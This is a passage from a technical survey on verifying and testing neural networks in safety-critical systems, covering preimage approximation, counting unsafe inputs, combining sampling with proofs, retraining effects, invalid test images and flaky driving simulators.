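| 0.025 | 156 | 18 | 0.0756 and 0.0869 |
| 0.0125 | 228 | 36 | 0.0784 and 0.0841 |

The outer approximation includes the small failure region from the start, because no bound can prove the corner cell at (0, 0) safe. The inner approximation includes none of the region until the cells have a side of 0.025.

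As with other grids, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At a side of 0.1, ten inputs require ten billion cells. Refining only the undecided cells reduces the count, but the growth is still exponential. These cells lie along the boundary, which has one dimension fewer than the input space, so with d inputs each halving of the side multiplies their number by about 2^(d−1), or 2 for two inputs and 512 for ten. With ten inputs, making the bracket ten times narrower requires about a billion times as many undecided cells.

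### Filling the preimage from inside

Square cells fit a slanted edge badly. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, build inner approximations from polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces at any angle. Several linear inequalities describe the target set of outputs, and the algorithm works as follows:

1. For each inequality, it computes a linear bound over the current input region. The inputs for which all these bounds guarantee the inequalities form a polytope inside the preimage.
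2. It adjusts the slopes α of the ReLU bounds to make this polytope as large as possible, estimating its volume from random points.
3. It picks the region where the polytope falls furthest short of the preimage, again according to random points, and splits it in two. The cut runs either through the middle of one input's range or along the surface where a ReLU unit switches on.
4. It repeats the first two steps on both halves, and continues until the polytopes fill a chosen share of the preimage or it reaches an iteration limit.

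The random points only guide the algorithm. Every polytope lies inside the preimage no matter which points are sampled, so a user can stop the algorithm at any time and still have a valid inner approximation.

For the example network, the bound needed in step 1 is an upper bound on the margin. For any slopes a and b between 0 and 1,

m ≤ 0.6 − a(s − 1) − 12b(0.1 − s)

With a = 1 and b = 0, the right-hand side is 1.6 − s, which is negative exactly on the large triangle. With a = 0 and b = 1, it is 12s − 0.6, which is negative exactly on the small one. No choice of a and b captures both triangles, because a linear function that is negative at two opposite corners is also negative between them. Step 2 selects the larger volume, so the first polytope is the large triangle, which has 98.5% of the failing area. If the target is 90%, the algorithm stops there and reports 98.5% coverage, even though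 it has missed one of the two failure regions. A target above 98.5% would make it split the square, and a cut along s = 1 yields both triangles exactly.

### Enclosing the preimage from outside

In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) compute outer approximations with an algorithm called INVPROP. It picks a direction c in the input space and searches for a number L such that c·x ≥ L for every x in the preimage. No input with c·x < L can then be a failure. Repeating this for many directions encloses the preimage in a polytope.

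Ordinary bound propagation uses only the limits on the inputs. INVPROP also uses the fact that the output must lie in the target set. For failures, where m(x) ≤ 0, it minimises

c·x + γ m(x), with γ ≥ 0

over the whole input region. At a failing input the second term is zero or negative, so this minimum can never exceed the smallest value of c·x among the failures. It is a valid L for any γ. Computing the minimum exactly would be too slow, so INVPROP uses linear bounds on the network to get a lower bound on it, and raises that bound by gradient ascent on γ and the slopes α.

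The output condition also tightens the limits on units inside the network, which improves the next round of bounds. In the right half of the example square, where x1 is at least 0.5, s lies between 0.5 and 2 and the second ReLU term is zero. The upper line of the ReLU relaxation gives m ≥ 0.6 − (s − 0.5)/1.5, so a failure requires s ≥ 1.4. For s between 1.4 and 2, the first unit is always active and the margin is exactly 1.6 − s, so the second round gives the exact bound, s ≥ 1.6. In the left half, the same procedure takes seven rounds to reach s ≤ 0.05.

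Cutting the square in half matters because a single polytope is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The smallest convex set around both triangles covers 43% of the square, more than five times the failing area. Kotha and colleagues saw the same effect in a small classifier that should recognise unfamiliar inputs. Even when they solved for each cut exactly, which took 26 minutes, one convex set had 1.47 times the volume of the preimage. Running INVPROP separately on four quarters of the input space lowered this ratio to 1.14 and took 12 seconds.

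Their main application is control. A user can ask which states lead into an obstacle at the next time step, and repeat the question to go further back. For a controller with a two-dimensional state, Kotha and colleagues went back ten steps and obtained a set with 1.46 times the true volume in 18 seconds. An earlier tool, ReBreach-LP, took 43 seconds, and its set was about 4,000 times too large. For a drone with a six-dimensional state and a single step back, INVPROP enclosed the dangerous states in a box with a volume of 0.0000249 after 214 seconds, against 0.064 after 662 seconds for ReBreach-LP. (The text of the paper calls this an improvement of 257 times, but the volumes imply about 2,570.)

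### How large a network can be mapped?

In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended the polytope algorithm to outer approximations. The table shows each approximation's volume relative to the preimage, its number of polytopes and its computing time.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Inner approximation | Outer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of parking area | 2 | 20 | 95% (4 polytopes, 1.1 s) | 108% (4 polytopes, 1.1 s) |
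| Vertical collision avoidance (average of 9) | 4 | 21 | 91% (15 polytopes, 11 s) | 104% (1 polytope, 1 s) |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 128 | 76% (66 polytopes, 31 s) | 125% (22 polytopes, 11 s) |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 128 | 75% (97 polytopes, 76 s) | 125% (90 polytopes, 72 s) |

The percentages mostly reflect the targets, which were 90% and 110% for the first two rows and 75% and 125% for the others. An exact method took an average of 53 minutes for the parking network and 106 minutes for the collision-avoidance networks, and could not handle the larger networks. On a controller with 512 hidden units, the 2023 version covered only 58% of the preimage after 21 minutes, while the 2024 version covered 75% in ten minutes.

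The 2023 study also tested a digit classifier with 784 inputs and six layers of 100 units. As in local robustness, each pixel could change by at most ε, and the preimage was the set of these inputs that the network classified correctly. With ε = 0.08, the polytopes covered 75% of the preimage in five minutes. With ε = 0.09, they covered only 17% in eight and a half minutes. When only a patch of pixels could change, the patch's position mattered more than its size. The polytopes covered 84% in ten seconds for a 7 by 7 pixel patch in a corner, but only 38% in nearly eight minutes for a 4 by 4 patch in the centre.

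Coverage in these experiments is an estimate from random points. For one image with ε = 0.04, the verifier α,β-CROWN stopped without an answer after 267 seconds, whereas two polytopes computed in three seconds covered every sampled point. A small uncovered region could still contain a counterexample, so this coverage doesn't prove robustness. Zhang and colleagues computed the polytopes' volume exactly to prove that the parking network gives the right answer on at least 95.2% of one parking area. The pseudocode in the 2024 version accepts an estimated volume instead, which weakens the guarantee.

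High coverage of the safe inputs can also leave the failure region poorly located. Suppose that 99% of all inputs are safe and the polytopes cover 75% of those. The failure region occupies 1% of the input space, but its only available outer approximation is the uncovered part, which occupies about 26%.

In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues extended PREMAP to convolutional networks, the usual type for images. They report speedups of at least ten times on control tasks and three times as many completed runs on the harder patch problems. Such claims are difficult to compare across papers because VNN-COMP scores only whether a property holds. Rounding also affects its verdicts near the boundary. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues created a separate category for counterexamples that met the output conditions only within a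 tolerance of 0.0001, and these could not disprove another tool's "safe" answer. Areas are less sensitive to rounding. Shifting the example network's pass/fail threshold by 0.0001 changes its failing area by only about 0.00004.

### Counting unsafe inputs

Sometimes an engineer needs only the size of the failure region, for example to choose between two networks that both have counterexamples. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the number of unsafe inputs divided by the total number of inputs in the set under study. The inputs can be counted because a computer stores numbers with limited precision.

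Their exact method uses a complete verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains any that fail and any that pass. If it contains both, the method halves the box and repeats the check on each half. Otherwise, all inputs in the box pass or all of them fail. If the boundary between passing and failing inputs is slanted, the splitting stops only when the boxes reach the precision of the inputs.

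Counting unsafe inputs is harder than deciding whether one exists. A single example proves that an unsafe input exists, but presenting 1,000 of them doesn't prove that there are no others. Marzari and colleagues proved that the counting problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT puzzle. They used the translation of puzzles into networks from the NP-completeness proof, in which each solution corresponds to exactly one unsafe input. The exact method took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and 64 hidden units. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours.

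Their faster method, CountingProVe, gives a lower bound that is correct with high probability:

1. It tries to count the unsafe inputs exactly, with a time limit of a fraction of a second.
2. If the time runs out, it samples some unsafe inputs and cuts the box at their median, so that each side has about half of them.
3. It keeps one side at random, discards the other and returns to step 1.
4. When a count succeeds after s cuts, it multiplies the number of unsafe inputs by 2^s and divides by a safety factor 2^β.
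5. It repeats the whole procedure t times and reports the smallest result as a share of all inputs.

Each unsafe input remains after s random choices with probability 1/2^s, so multiplying the number that remain by 2^s gives the right total on average, however uneven the cuts are. If each result is then divided by 2^β, the probability that a single result exceeds the true number is at most 2^−β, and the probability that all t results do is at most 2^−βt. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the second limit is 0.8%. Running the method on the safe inputs gives an upper bound on the unsafe ones in the same way, and poor cuts only loosen the bounds.

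For one of the ACAS Xu networks, CountingProVe bounded the violation rate of one property between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours. Plain sampling looks better here. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 13,000 uniformly random inputs give an equally narrow interval with 99% confidence, and a network this small can process them in seconds. CountingProVe's guarantee is also probabilistic, so the extra computing time does not produce a proof.

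### Safe regions with a confidence level

A count doesn't show where the unsafe inputs are. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) instead list boxes of safe inputs, using a method called ε-ProVe. It draws n random inputs from a box and runs the network on them. It declares the box safe if all pass and unsafe if all fail, and it splits the box if the results are mixed. The parameter ε sets the smallest side a box may have.

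The guarantee is that at least a fraction R of a box declared safe really is safe, with confidence

α = 1 − Rⁿ

This is the calculation behind the 3/n rule, applied to each box. For R = 99% and α = 99%, n is 459. The guarantee therefore allows up to 1% of a "safe" box to fail, and there is a 1% risk that more of it does. The confidence applies to each box separately, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of boxes.

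Suppose ε-ProVe first splits the example network's input space at x1 = 0.5. The only failures in the left half are in the small failure region, which covers 0.25% of that half. There is a 32% chance that all 459 samples pass, in which case ε-ProVe declares the whole half safe, including the worst failure at (0, 0), which interval bounds would never do. The guarantee still holds, because 99.75% of the half is safe.

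In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) use a random forest (a collection of randomised decision trees) to propose boxes, then refine them by drawing more samples. Their guarantees are also statistical, and apply to both the purity of a box (the share of it that belongs to the preimage) and how much of the preimage the boxes cover together.

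### When some inputs are more likely than others

Marzari and colleagues write that the violation rate can be read as the probability of violating the property. This is correct only if all inputs are equally likely. Under the input density 4(1 − x1)(1 − x2), which favours slow driving in clear air, the example network has a failure probability of 0.0091. This is below the grid's guaranteed bracket for the failing area, 0.06 to 0.11.

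An engineer can get a valid bracket for the failure probability by adding up the cells' probabilities instead of their areas. The 6 failing cells have a total probability of 0.0026 and the 5 undecided ones 0.0405, so the failure probability lies between 0.0026 and 0.0431. The corner cell at (0, 0) makes up only a fifth of the undecided area but 89% of the undecided probability. A method that refines by volume would not prioritize this cell. Splitting only this cell into quarters, and then splitting the one quarter that remains undecided, narrows the bracket to between 0.0050 and 0.0142.

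The weighting is easy here because the density has a simple formula and the cells are squares. Weighting polytopes in many dimensions usually requires sampling. Björklund and colleagues added non-uniform distributions and confidence intervals to PREMAP, but an interval estimated from samples holds only with a stated confidence, even when the result for every polytope is proven. If the traffic changes, the engineer has to recalculate the weights, but the proofs about the cells remain valid.

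## Why do the three approaches give different answers about one system?

Suppose three teams examine the example network under the density that favours slow driving in clear air. One team runs a local search and finds many failures, all in fast driving and thick fog. Another team runs random scenarios and estimates a failure probability of about 0.9%. The third team runs a verifier, which returns "unsafe" with one counterexample. All three results are correct. They differ because each team asked a different question and needed different information to answer it.

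| | Search-based testing | Statistical sampling | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Where is a failure? | How probable is failure? | Is failure impossible? |
| What the tester must know | A margin that falls as failure gets closer | The operational distribution | A mathematical model of the system and an exact set of inputs |
| Output | A list of failing scenarios | A probability with a confidence interval | "Safe", "unsafe" with a counterexample, or "unknown" |
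| Meaning if no failure turns up | This search did not find one | After n random runs, the failure probability is probably below 3/n | "Safe": the model has no failure in the set. "Unknown": nothing |
| Main users | Developers, and monitor designers if the search maps the boundary | Certifiers | Certifiers, and monitor designers if the verifier maps whole regions |

A developer who has to repair the system can use a list of failing scenarios immediately, however unlikely they are. A certifier needs evidence that matches the wording of the requirement. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) quotes a definition of certification as a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. "The network never advises a climb into another aircraft" needs a proof, while "the network misses at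 most one runway in 10,000 approaches" needs a probability. For ordinary aviation software, the standard DO-178C requires tests of all the conditions that contribute to a decision in the code. A trained network has no such hand-written conditions, and in 2021 Tambon and colleagues knew of no released standard that dealt specifically with certifying machine learning.

The designer of a runtime monitor needs to know where every failure region lies. The designer can't work out when the monitor should step in from a failure probability of 0.9%, and a single counterexample shows only one case where it should.

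One analysis can sometimes answer several questions. Moss and colleagues argue that estimating the failure probability also accomplishes falsification and finds the most likely failure, because the estimate requires a collection of failures that the tester can pick from. This works only if the collection includes failures from every important region.

### Finding faults and estimating reliability

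Testers of ordinary software distinguish debug testing, which looks for faults to remove, from operational testing, which estimates how reliable the software will be in use. A passing run is mostly wasted in debug testing, so testers choose inputs likely to cause failures. Operational testing needs inputs that resemble those in use, and nearly all runs of a good system therefore pass. The two goals can also rank repairs differently. In the example network, the order of importance of the two triangles reverses when slow driving in clear air is common.

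Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, tried to use one set of tests both to estimate accuracy and to find failures. In their setting, a team has a large collection of unlabeled images from actual use and can label only a few hundred by hand. A random sample of 200 images gives an unbiased estimate of a classifier's accuracy, but if the classifier misreads 1% of images, the sample contains about two failures, too few to learn much from.

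Their method, DeepEST, gives every image a score for how likely the network is to misread it. The score can come from the network's own confidence, from the distance between the image and the training data (measured by how strongly the network's neurons respond), or from a combination of the two. The method then works as follows:

1. It draws the first image at random, and a person labels it.
2. For each later draw, it uses the scores with a probability of 80% and picks at random from the remaining images otherwise. The scores come into play once the sample contains an image with a sufficiently suspicious score. From then on, images with higher scores are more likely to be drawn.
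3. It notes the probability q with which it selected the image, and a person labels that image too.
4. It estimates the share of misread images in the whole collection of N images as

(failures found so far + y/q) / N

where y is 1 if the network misread the new image and 0 if not. The term y/q estimates how many failures remain among the images not yet drawn. The final estimate is the average over all draws.

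This is importance sampling on a finite collection. A fifth of the draws are random, so every image has some chance of being selected, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

Guerriero and colleagues tested the method on five image classifiers, with 200 labelled images per run and 30 runs per classifier. In the table, precision is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the method, so a value above 1 means the method had a lower error than random sampling.

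| Classifier and images | Share misread | Failures, random sample | Failures, confidence score | Failures, combined score | Precision, confidence score | Precision, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, digits | 0.95% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| LeNet5, digits | 1.3% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| VGG16, 10 classes of photographs | 6.4% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
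| ConvNet12, 10 classes of photographs | 19.3% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, 100 classes of photographs | 29.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

On all five classifiers, the confidence score found the most failures but gave less precise estimates than random sampling. The combined score found fewer failures than the confidence score, but its estimates were better than those of random sampling on three classifiers. With 30 runs each, a ratio between roughly 0.5 and 2 could be due to chance, so only the combined score's three gains and the confidence score's two large losses on VGG16 are clear. The paper's abstract claims 5 to 30 times as many failures as existing methods. That matches the results on the digits, but on the photographs with 100 classes even the confidence score found only 2.3 times as many as random sampling.

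The losses on VGG16 probably come from images that the network misclassifies with high confidence. Sampling by the score almost never selects these images, so practically only the fifth of the draws made at random can find them. Each one found has a weight of nearly 5 and lowers the estimated accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. For VGG16 with ten classes, a precision of 0.14 corresponds to a typical error of almost 5 points, compared with a standard error of 1.7 points for a random sample of 200.

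DeepEST is therefore most useful when failures are rare and the score predicts them well. On the most accurate classifier, the combined score's advantage in precision was greatest with the smallest samples. On the least accurate one, random sampling was more precise with 50 and 100 images.

When DeepEST used the confidence score to select images for LeNet5, 33% of them were failures, although the network misclassifies only 1.3% of the collection. DeepEST can correct for this because the probability of every draw is known. Nobody can convert an evolutionary search's share of failing runs into a failure rate in this way, because the chance that it runs a particular scenario depends on a long history of selection, crossover and mutation.

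### What "unsafe" leaves open

A verifier returns "unsafe" whether one input in a billion violates the property or half of them do. The violation rate of Marzari and colleagues measures the fraction of inputs that violate the property, and sampling can estimate it.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) compares estimated probabilities with formal verification results for a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network has six inputs and 500 properties to check. Verifiers had already established that 328 of the properties hold and 172 do not. For each property, Webb and colleagues treated every permitted input as equally likely and estimated the probability of a violation by adaptive multilevel splitting, with 10,000 inputs per level.

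Splitting moves its level towards the failure threshold until it gets there, so it never stops if the property holds. Webb and colleagues therefore had to add one stopping rule. Each new level lowers the running estimate of the failure probability, and once that estimate falls below a chosen minimum, their algorithm stops and reports zero.

The method estimated a violation rate of zero for all 328 properties that hold and found a counterexample for each of the 172 others. A typical run took three seconds. For the properties that inputs violate fairly often, the estimates agreed with those from ten billion plain random samples. An engineer can use the estimates to rank the 172 violated properties by how often inputs violate them, which can't be done knowing only whether each property holds.

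A network's violation probability is mostly consistent with a verifier's verdict. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls the probability a generalisation of the verdict, because it is zero if no counterexample exists and otherwise gives the probability that an input is one. But a violation probability of zero doesn't prove that there are no counterexamples. If a network failed only where x1 and x2 are exactly equal, its failures would form a line with no area, so their probability under any smooth density would be zero, yet a verifier would still be correct to report the network as unsafe.

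Which answer matters more depends on where the inputs come from. A violation that occurs once in a billion runs may be acceptable if weather and traffic produce the inputs by chance. But an attacker who chooses the inputs needs only one counterexample they can reach, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the nearest counterexample may then matter more than how common counterexamples are.

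### When no failure turns up

Suppose a developer has repaired the large triangle of the example network and doesn't know about the small one, which covers 0.125% of the square. A local search from 50 random starting points will probably miss it. A sampler who draws 300 scenarios uniformly has a 69% chance of seeing no failure, and would then report a failure probability below 1%. A verifier tries the point with the lowest bound, (0, 0), and returns it as a counterexample. The sampler's and verifier's statements are both true, and the developer would be mistaken only in taking the failed search as evidence of safety.

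Small samples often contain no failures even when the system does fail. Guerriero and colleagues report that 18 of 30 small random samples for their most accurate classifier contained none, so those samples gave an estimated accuracy of 100% instead of the true 99.05%.

Even a very large sample can miss every failure. In the collision experiment of Webb and colleagues, ten billion random inputs per property included no counterexample for 8 of the 172 violated properties. By the 3/n rule, one could conclude that fewer than about 3 inputs in ten billion violate each of these 8 properties, but it would be wrong to conclude that the properties hold.

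In *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities*, Malik, Tariq and Akhtar (2026) ran a second kind of test and found counterexamples that a large random test had missed. They studied controllers that guide a wheeled robot or a drone onto a path. These controllers stop working in certain states, such as when the robot's speed is zero, so an engineer has to know which starting states lead to the path without entering one of those states. The controller is a formula, and the learned component is a neural network that estimates the set of safe starting states.

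The network represents a function of the state that should fall as the robot approaches the path. The whole estimated region is safe if a small core of it is safe and the function falls within a few time units of starting from any other state in the region. Malik and colleagues drew a million random states, looked for states from which the function did not fall, and shrank the region until it contained none of those they found. They did this for four separately trained networks on each of three problems: a robot on a circular path, a robot on a wavy path and a drone on a loop.

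They then drew another million random states for each problem and simulated the robot or drone from every state that at least one of the four networks had classified as safe. On the circular path, they simulated 641,790 states and found one that was unsafe. They also found one unsafe state in each of the other two problems. If an estimated region contains an unsafe state, the function does not decrease somewhere in that region, so the earlier test must have missed counterexamples in at least one region per problem.

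The three remaining failures do not contradict the statistics. A million samples without a counterexample show, with 99.9999% confidence, only that counterexamples cover at most 0.0014% of the space.

A more serious difficulty is that a tiny set of counterexamples can make a large set of starting states unsafe. Malik and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kenanian and colleagues on this point. Suppose the car in the lane example halves its distance from the centre at every step but swerves off the road whenever it is within 1 centimetre of the centre. In a lane that extends 2 metres to either side, the controller makes this error at only 0.5% of positions. But the car reaches those positions wherever it starts, and takes seven steps to do so from a metre away. Testing single steps at random positions would therefore give an error rate of 0.5%, even though every complete drive ends in failure.

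For this reason, Malik and colleagues base their safety figure on the complete simulations. They conclude that unsafe states in the estimated regions take up at most 0.0017% of the state space, again with 99.9999% confidence. This limit assumes the simulations are accurate.

### What survives retraining

Developers often respond to failures by retraining the network. Retraining changes its weights, and the earlier results describe the old weights.

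A list of failing scenarios remains useful for regression testing. The developer can rerun them all on the new network, and any that still fail are counterexamples for it too. The scenarios that now pass prove little. If retraining shrinks the large triangle of the example network to the points where x1 + x2 is above 1.9, the old counterexample (0.9, 0.9) passes but (1, 1) still fails. If the developer trained the new network on the listed scenarios, it may have learned those and little else.

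An estimated failure probability doesn't carry over to a new network, but much of the work behind it can be reused. The operational distribution stays the same because it describes the traffic, not the network. A proposal for importance sampling also remains valid as long as it covers all possible failures, although it may now sample the wrong scenarios too often and need more runs. In DeepEST's setting, the labels depend only on the images, so a team can run the new network on the same 200 images and reuse the recorded selection probabilities. This is fair only if nobody used those images to train the new network or to choose it from several candidates. Malik and colleagues follow a similar rule. They repeatedly search for counterexamples and train on them, but fix the network before drawing the million samples for the final test.

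A proof about a network holds only for the weights that the verifier analysed, but its conclusion may still be true after a small change to them if the proven margin is large enough. In the example network, the margin is at least 0.2 when both inputs lie between 0.1 and 0.7, so this box stays safe if retraining changes the margin by less than 0.2 everywhere in it. That limit on the change also needs a proof, for example one that treats the difference between the old and new networks as a single network.

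A proof that doesn't involve the learned component doesn't have to be repeated when that component changes. In the study by Malik and colleagues, the core of the safe region follows from the formulas for the controller and the robot, so they verified it once per problem and used it for all four networks. Sharifi and colleagues seek the same advantage with a boundary that holds for any detector.

Retraining can also make a system worse in ways that a narrow retest would miss. Webb and colleagues followed a digit classifier through 100 rounds of training meant to make it robust to small changes in pixel values, up to 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier was already mostly robust to changes of that size at the start, and the training made it more robust to changes of 0.2. But its robustness to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds, which a retest only at 0.1 would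 not have shown.

Even retraining with the same method can change the result. The four drone networks of Malik and colleagues differed only in their random seed, but their estimated regions covered between 13.5% and 22.9% of the safe starting states. Part of this spread comes from the random draws in the final test.

### Combining the approaches

Each approach can be used where another is slow or inconclusive. The simplest combination is to look for a counterexample before attempting a proof, as many verifiers do internally. On the 500 collision properties, splitting found counterexamples to all 172 that are violated, in seconds each, which would leave a verifier only the 328 that hold. Plain random sampling found counterexamples to 164. This network is small enough for verifiers to handle all 500 properties anyway, so the time saved matters more for larger networks.

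Sampling can also continue where a proof runs out of time or memory. For the digit classifier, Webb and colleagues compared splitting with a method by Wong and Kolter that can prove a classifier robust around a given image. The proof method needed too much memory for pixel changes of 0.2 and 0.3 at any stage of training, and for changes of 0.1 before round 32, while splitting worked in every case. Where both methods work, the share of images with a proof is a lower limit on the share for which the classifier is robust. The share for which splitting finds no counterexample is an upper limit, because a counterexample shows that the classifier is not robust around that image. A slower, complete verifier could then concentrate on the images with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

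A proof can in turn make a test more conclusive. No finite simulation can show that a robot will stay out of trouble forever. Malik and colleagues solved this problem with the core of the safe region, which they checked with interval bounds and branch and bound. Once the robot enters the core, it stays safe, so a simulation can stop there. Every sampled state that reached the core did so within 8 time units. (They call the core "verified, not proved", because the check relies on the accuracy of a numerical library.)

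The combination also covers far more than the verified core alone. On the circular path, the core contains 6.4% of the safe starting states, and adding the region tested by sampling raises the average coverage to 72.0%. On the wavy path, coverage rises from 1.1% to 83.4%. For the drone, the core's coverage is negligible and the combination covers 19.1%. The guarantee is weaker outside the core, where the second test found all of its unsafe states.

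An engineer can also prove as much as possible first and sample only the rest. On the example network's grid of 100 cells, interval bounds left 5 cells undecided. Under the density that favours slow driving, these have a total probability of 0.0405, and the cells proved to fail add 0.0026. The failure probability is therefore

P_fail = 0.0026 + 0.0405 × (share of runs that fail in the undecided cells)

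The engineer draws scenarios from the undecided cells in proportion to the density. About 16% of these scenarios fail, so about 270 runs give a standard error of 10% of P_fail, compared with 10,900 runs for plain sampling. Importance sampling from the wrong corner missed the small failure region, but this method cannot, because the region's cell is among the undecided ones.

The same approach also strengthens a result when testing finds no failures. For example, a verifier might prove another system safe except for undecided inputs with a total probability of 4%. If 300 random runs among those inputs all pass, the 3/n rule limits the failure rate there to 1%, and therefore the overall failure probability to 0.04%. Without the proof, the same limit would take about 7,500 passing runs. The number of runs saved depends on how much the verifier can prove. For a complete car with cameras and traffic,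 it may leave nearly all inputs undecided, and the engineer would then need about as many runs as with sampling alone.

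## When does a failure found in a model count as a real one?

Searches, random samples and proofs all examine a model of the system and its surroundings. A generated image stands in for a photograph, a simulator for the road, and a set of equations for the car. If the model is wrong, a failure found in it may never occur in reality, and a real failure may not show up in it. (A wrong operational distribution is a separate problem, which mainly distorts estimates of the failure probability.)

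### Images that nobody can read

Ordinary software can reject a meaningless input, as a square root function does when given a negative number, but a classifier trained on pictures of animals will label a picture of a car as some animal. A tool that generates test images can therefore report "failures" on images that have no correct label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. A valid image can be unrealistic, such as a digitally altered picture of a dog that looks very strange but is still recognisable as a dog.

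One study used five tools to generate misclassified images of handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects. Two people from a group of 220 judged each image and could answer that it showed nothing of the expected kind. The two judges agreed on whether the image was valid in 914 cases. They rejected 95 of these images (about 10%), mostly house numbers.

A valid image can also produce a false alarm. The tools change an image with a known label and keep that label for the changed image. If the changes turn a 5 into a 1 and the network answers "1", the tool reports a failure even though the network is correct. The table shows how often people found an image valid and, among the valid images, how often they still saw the original digit.

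| Tool | What it alters | Digits: valid | Digits: same label | House numbers: valid | House numbers: same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | Code of a generative model | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generative model | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | Shapes of strokes | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

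Changed labels were the bigger problem. On house numbers, Sinvad produced mostly readable images, but only about 8% of its reported failures were real. DLFuzz had the best validity because it adds barely visible noise. Riccio and Tonella point out that such noise rarely occurs outside deliberate attacks, so these failures matter more for security than for ordinary use.

Invalid inputs are most harmful in search-based testing, because a search moves towards inputs that score well on its fitness function, even if they are unreadable images. A random sample of images from actual use avoids the problem. A proof over a box of pixel values covers both meaningful and meaningless images, which makes the property harder to prove but doesn't make a "safe" verdict wrong.

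Researchers have tested automatic validators as one remedy. These validators learn from the classifier's training images to compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. They reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so a large error marks an image as invalid. Two such validators agreed with people in 78% of cases on average, but much less often on some sets of images. On DeepXplore's digits, one of them rejected 65 of the 75 images that people could read and accepted all 18 that people had rejected. Both validators accepted every photograph of everyday objects, so their 87% agreement there is just the share of images that people found valid. Neither validator checks whether the original label still applies, so testers still need people for that.

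### Verdicts that change on repetition

A tester can fix the random seed of a simulator and still get different results from the same scenario. Software testers call such a test flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, reran random tests in five set-ups with the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. Depending on the set-up and the requirement, the verdict changed between runs in 1% to 74% of the tests. In one test, the car avoided a bicycle on the first run and hit it on the second, and both runs looked realistic. In another, the car behaved normally on one run but left the road for no visible reason on a later run and crashed into a building.

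Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, tried to isolate the simulator's share of the problem. They ran a driving network with frozen weights through 128 CARLA scenarios, ten times each. In 40 scenarios (31%), the number of safety violations varied between runs. In one, the car drove through a street barrier every time, but a faulty collision sensor reported between zero and five collisions. In another, the car met a red car at a junction and got through safely on some runs, got stuck on others, and hit the red car on the rest. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that tiny rounding differences in the positions of other vehicles grew until they changed the outcome. In a simpler simulator, MetaDrive, each of 200 scenarios gave the same results every time it was run, though with a different driving network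 and simpler traffic.

Flaky tests harm searches most. A search usually runs each scenario once, so it may discard a dangerous scenario that happens to pass. Amini and colleagues compared two random searches, one that ran each scenario once and one that ran it several times and kept the worst result. The second found between 12 and 888 more failures. Some increase is inevitable, since a scenario that fails on 10% of runs has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten. The number of failures found therefore depends on how many times the tester runs each scenario, so comparing search methods by this number can be misleading. Flaky tests harm random sampling less because it averages over the variation, but its estimate then includes failures that the simulator causes. Proofs don't depend on a simulator's repeatability.

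Some testers discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), for example, discarded 1% to 5% of its tests for this reason. This can remove the most informative tests. Suppose that simulator noise shifts the margin of the example network by up to 0.05 in either direction. The verdict can then change wherever the true margin is within 0.05 of zero, in a strip along each boundary. Discarding the scenarios in these strips would remove 4% of the square, including nearly a quarter of all failing inputs.

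Amini and colleagues instead trained classifiers to recognise a flaky test from one run. In three set-ups, the classifiers scored between 82% and 96% on the F1 measure, which combines the share of flaky tests found with the share of alarms that are correct, and they did better than a simple rule that needed at least two runs. The tester still has to repeat the tests that the classifier flags. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator before the main experiment by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per run. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes another remedy, using two simulators and favouring tests on which they agree, but this cannot help with errors that both simulators share.

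### Component errors and system failures

In offline testing, a network receives a fixed series of images, and the tester compares its outputs with the right answers. In online testing, the network steers a simulated car, so each output affects the next image. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, ran both kinds of test on three steering networks in 90 scenarios each. A network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees. It passed online if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane. These are the combined results:

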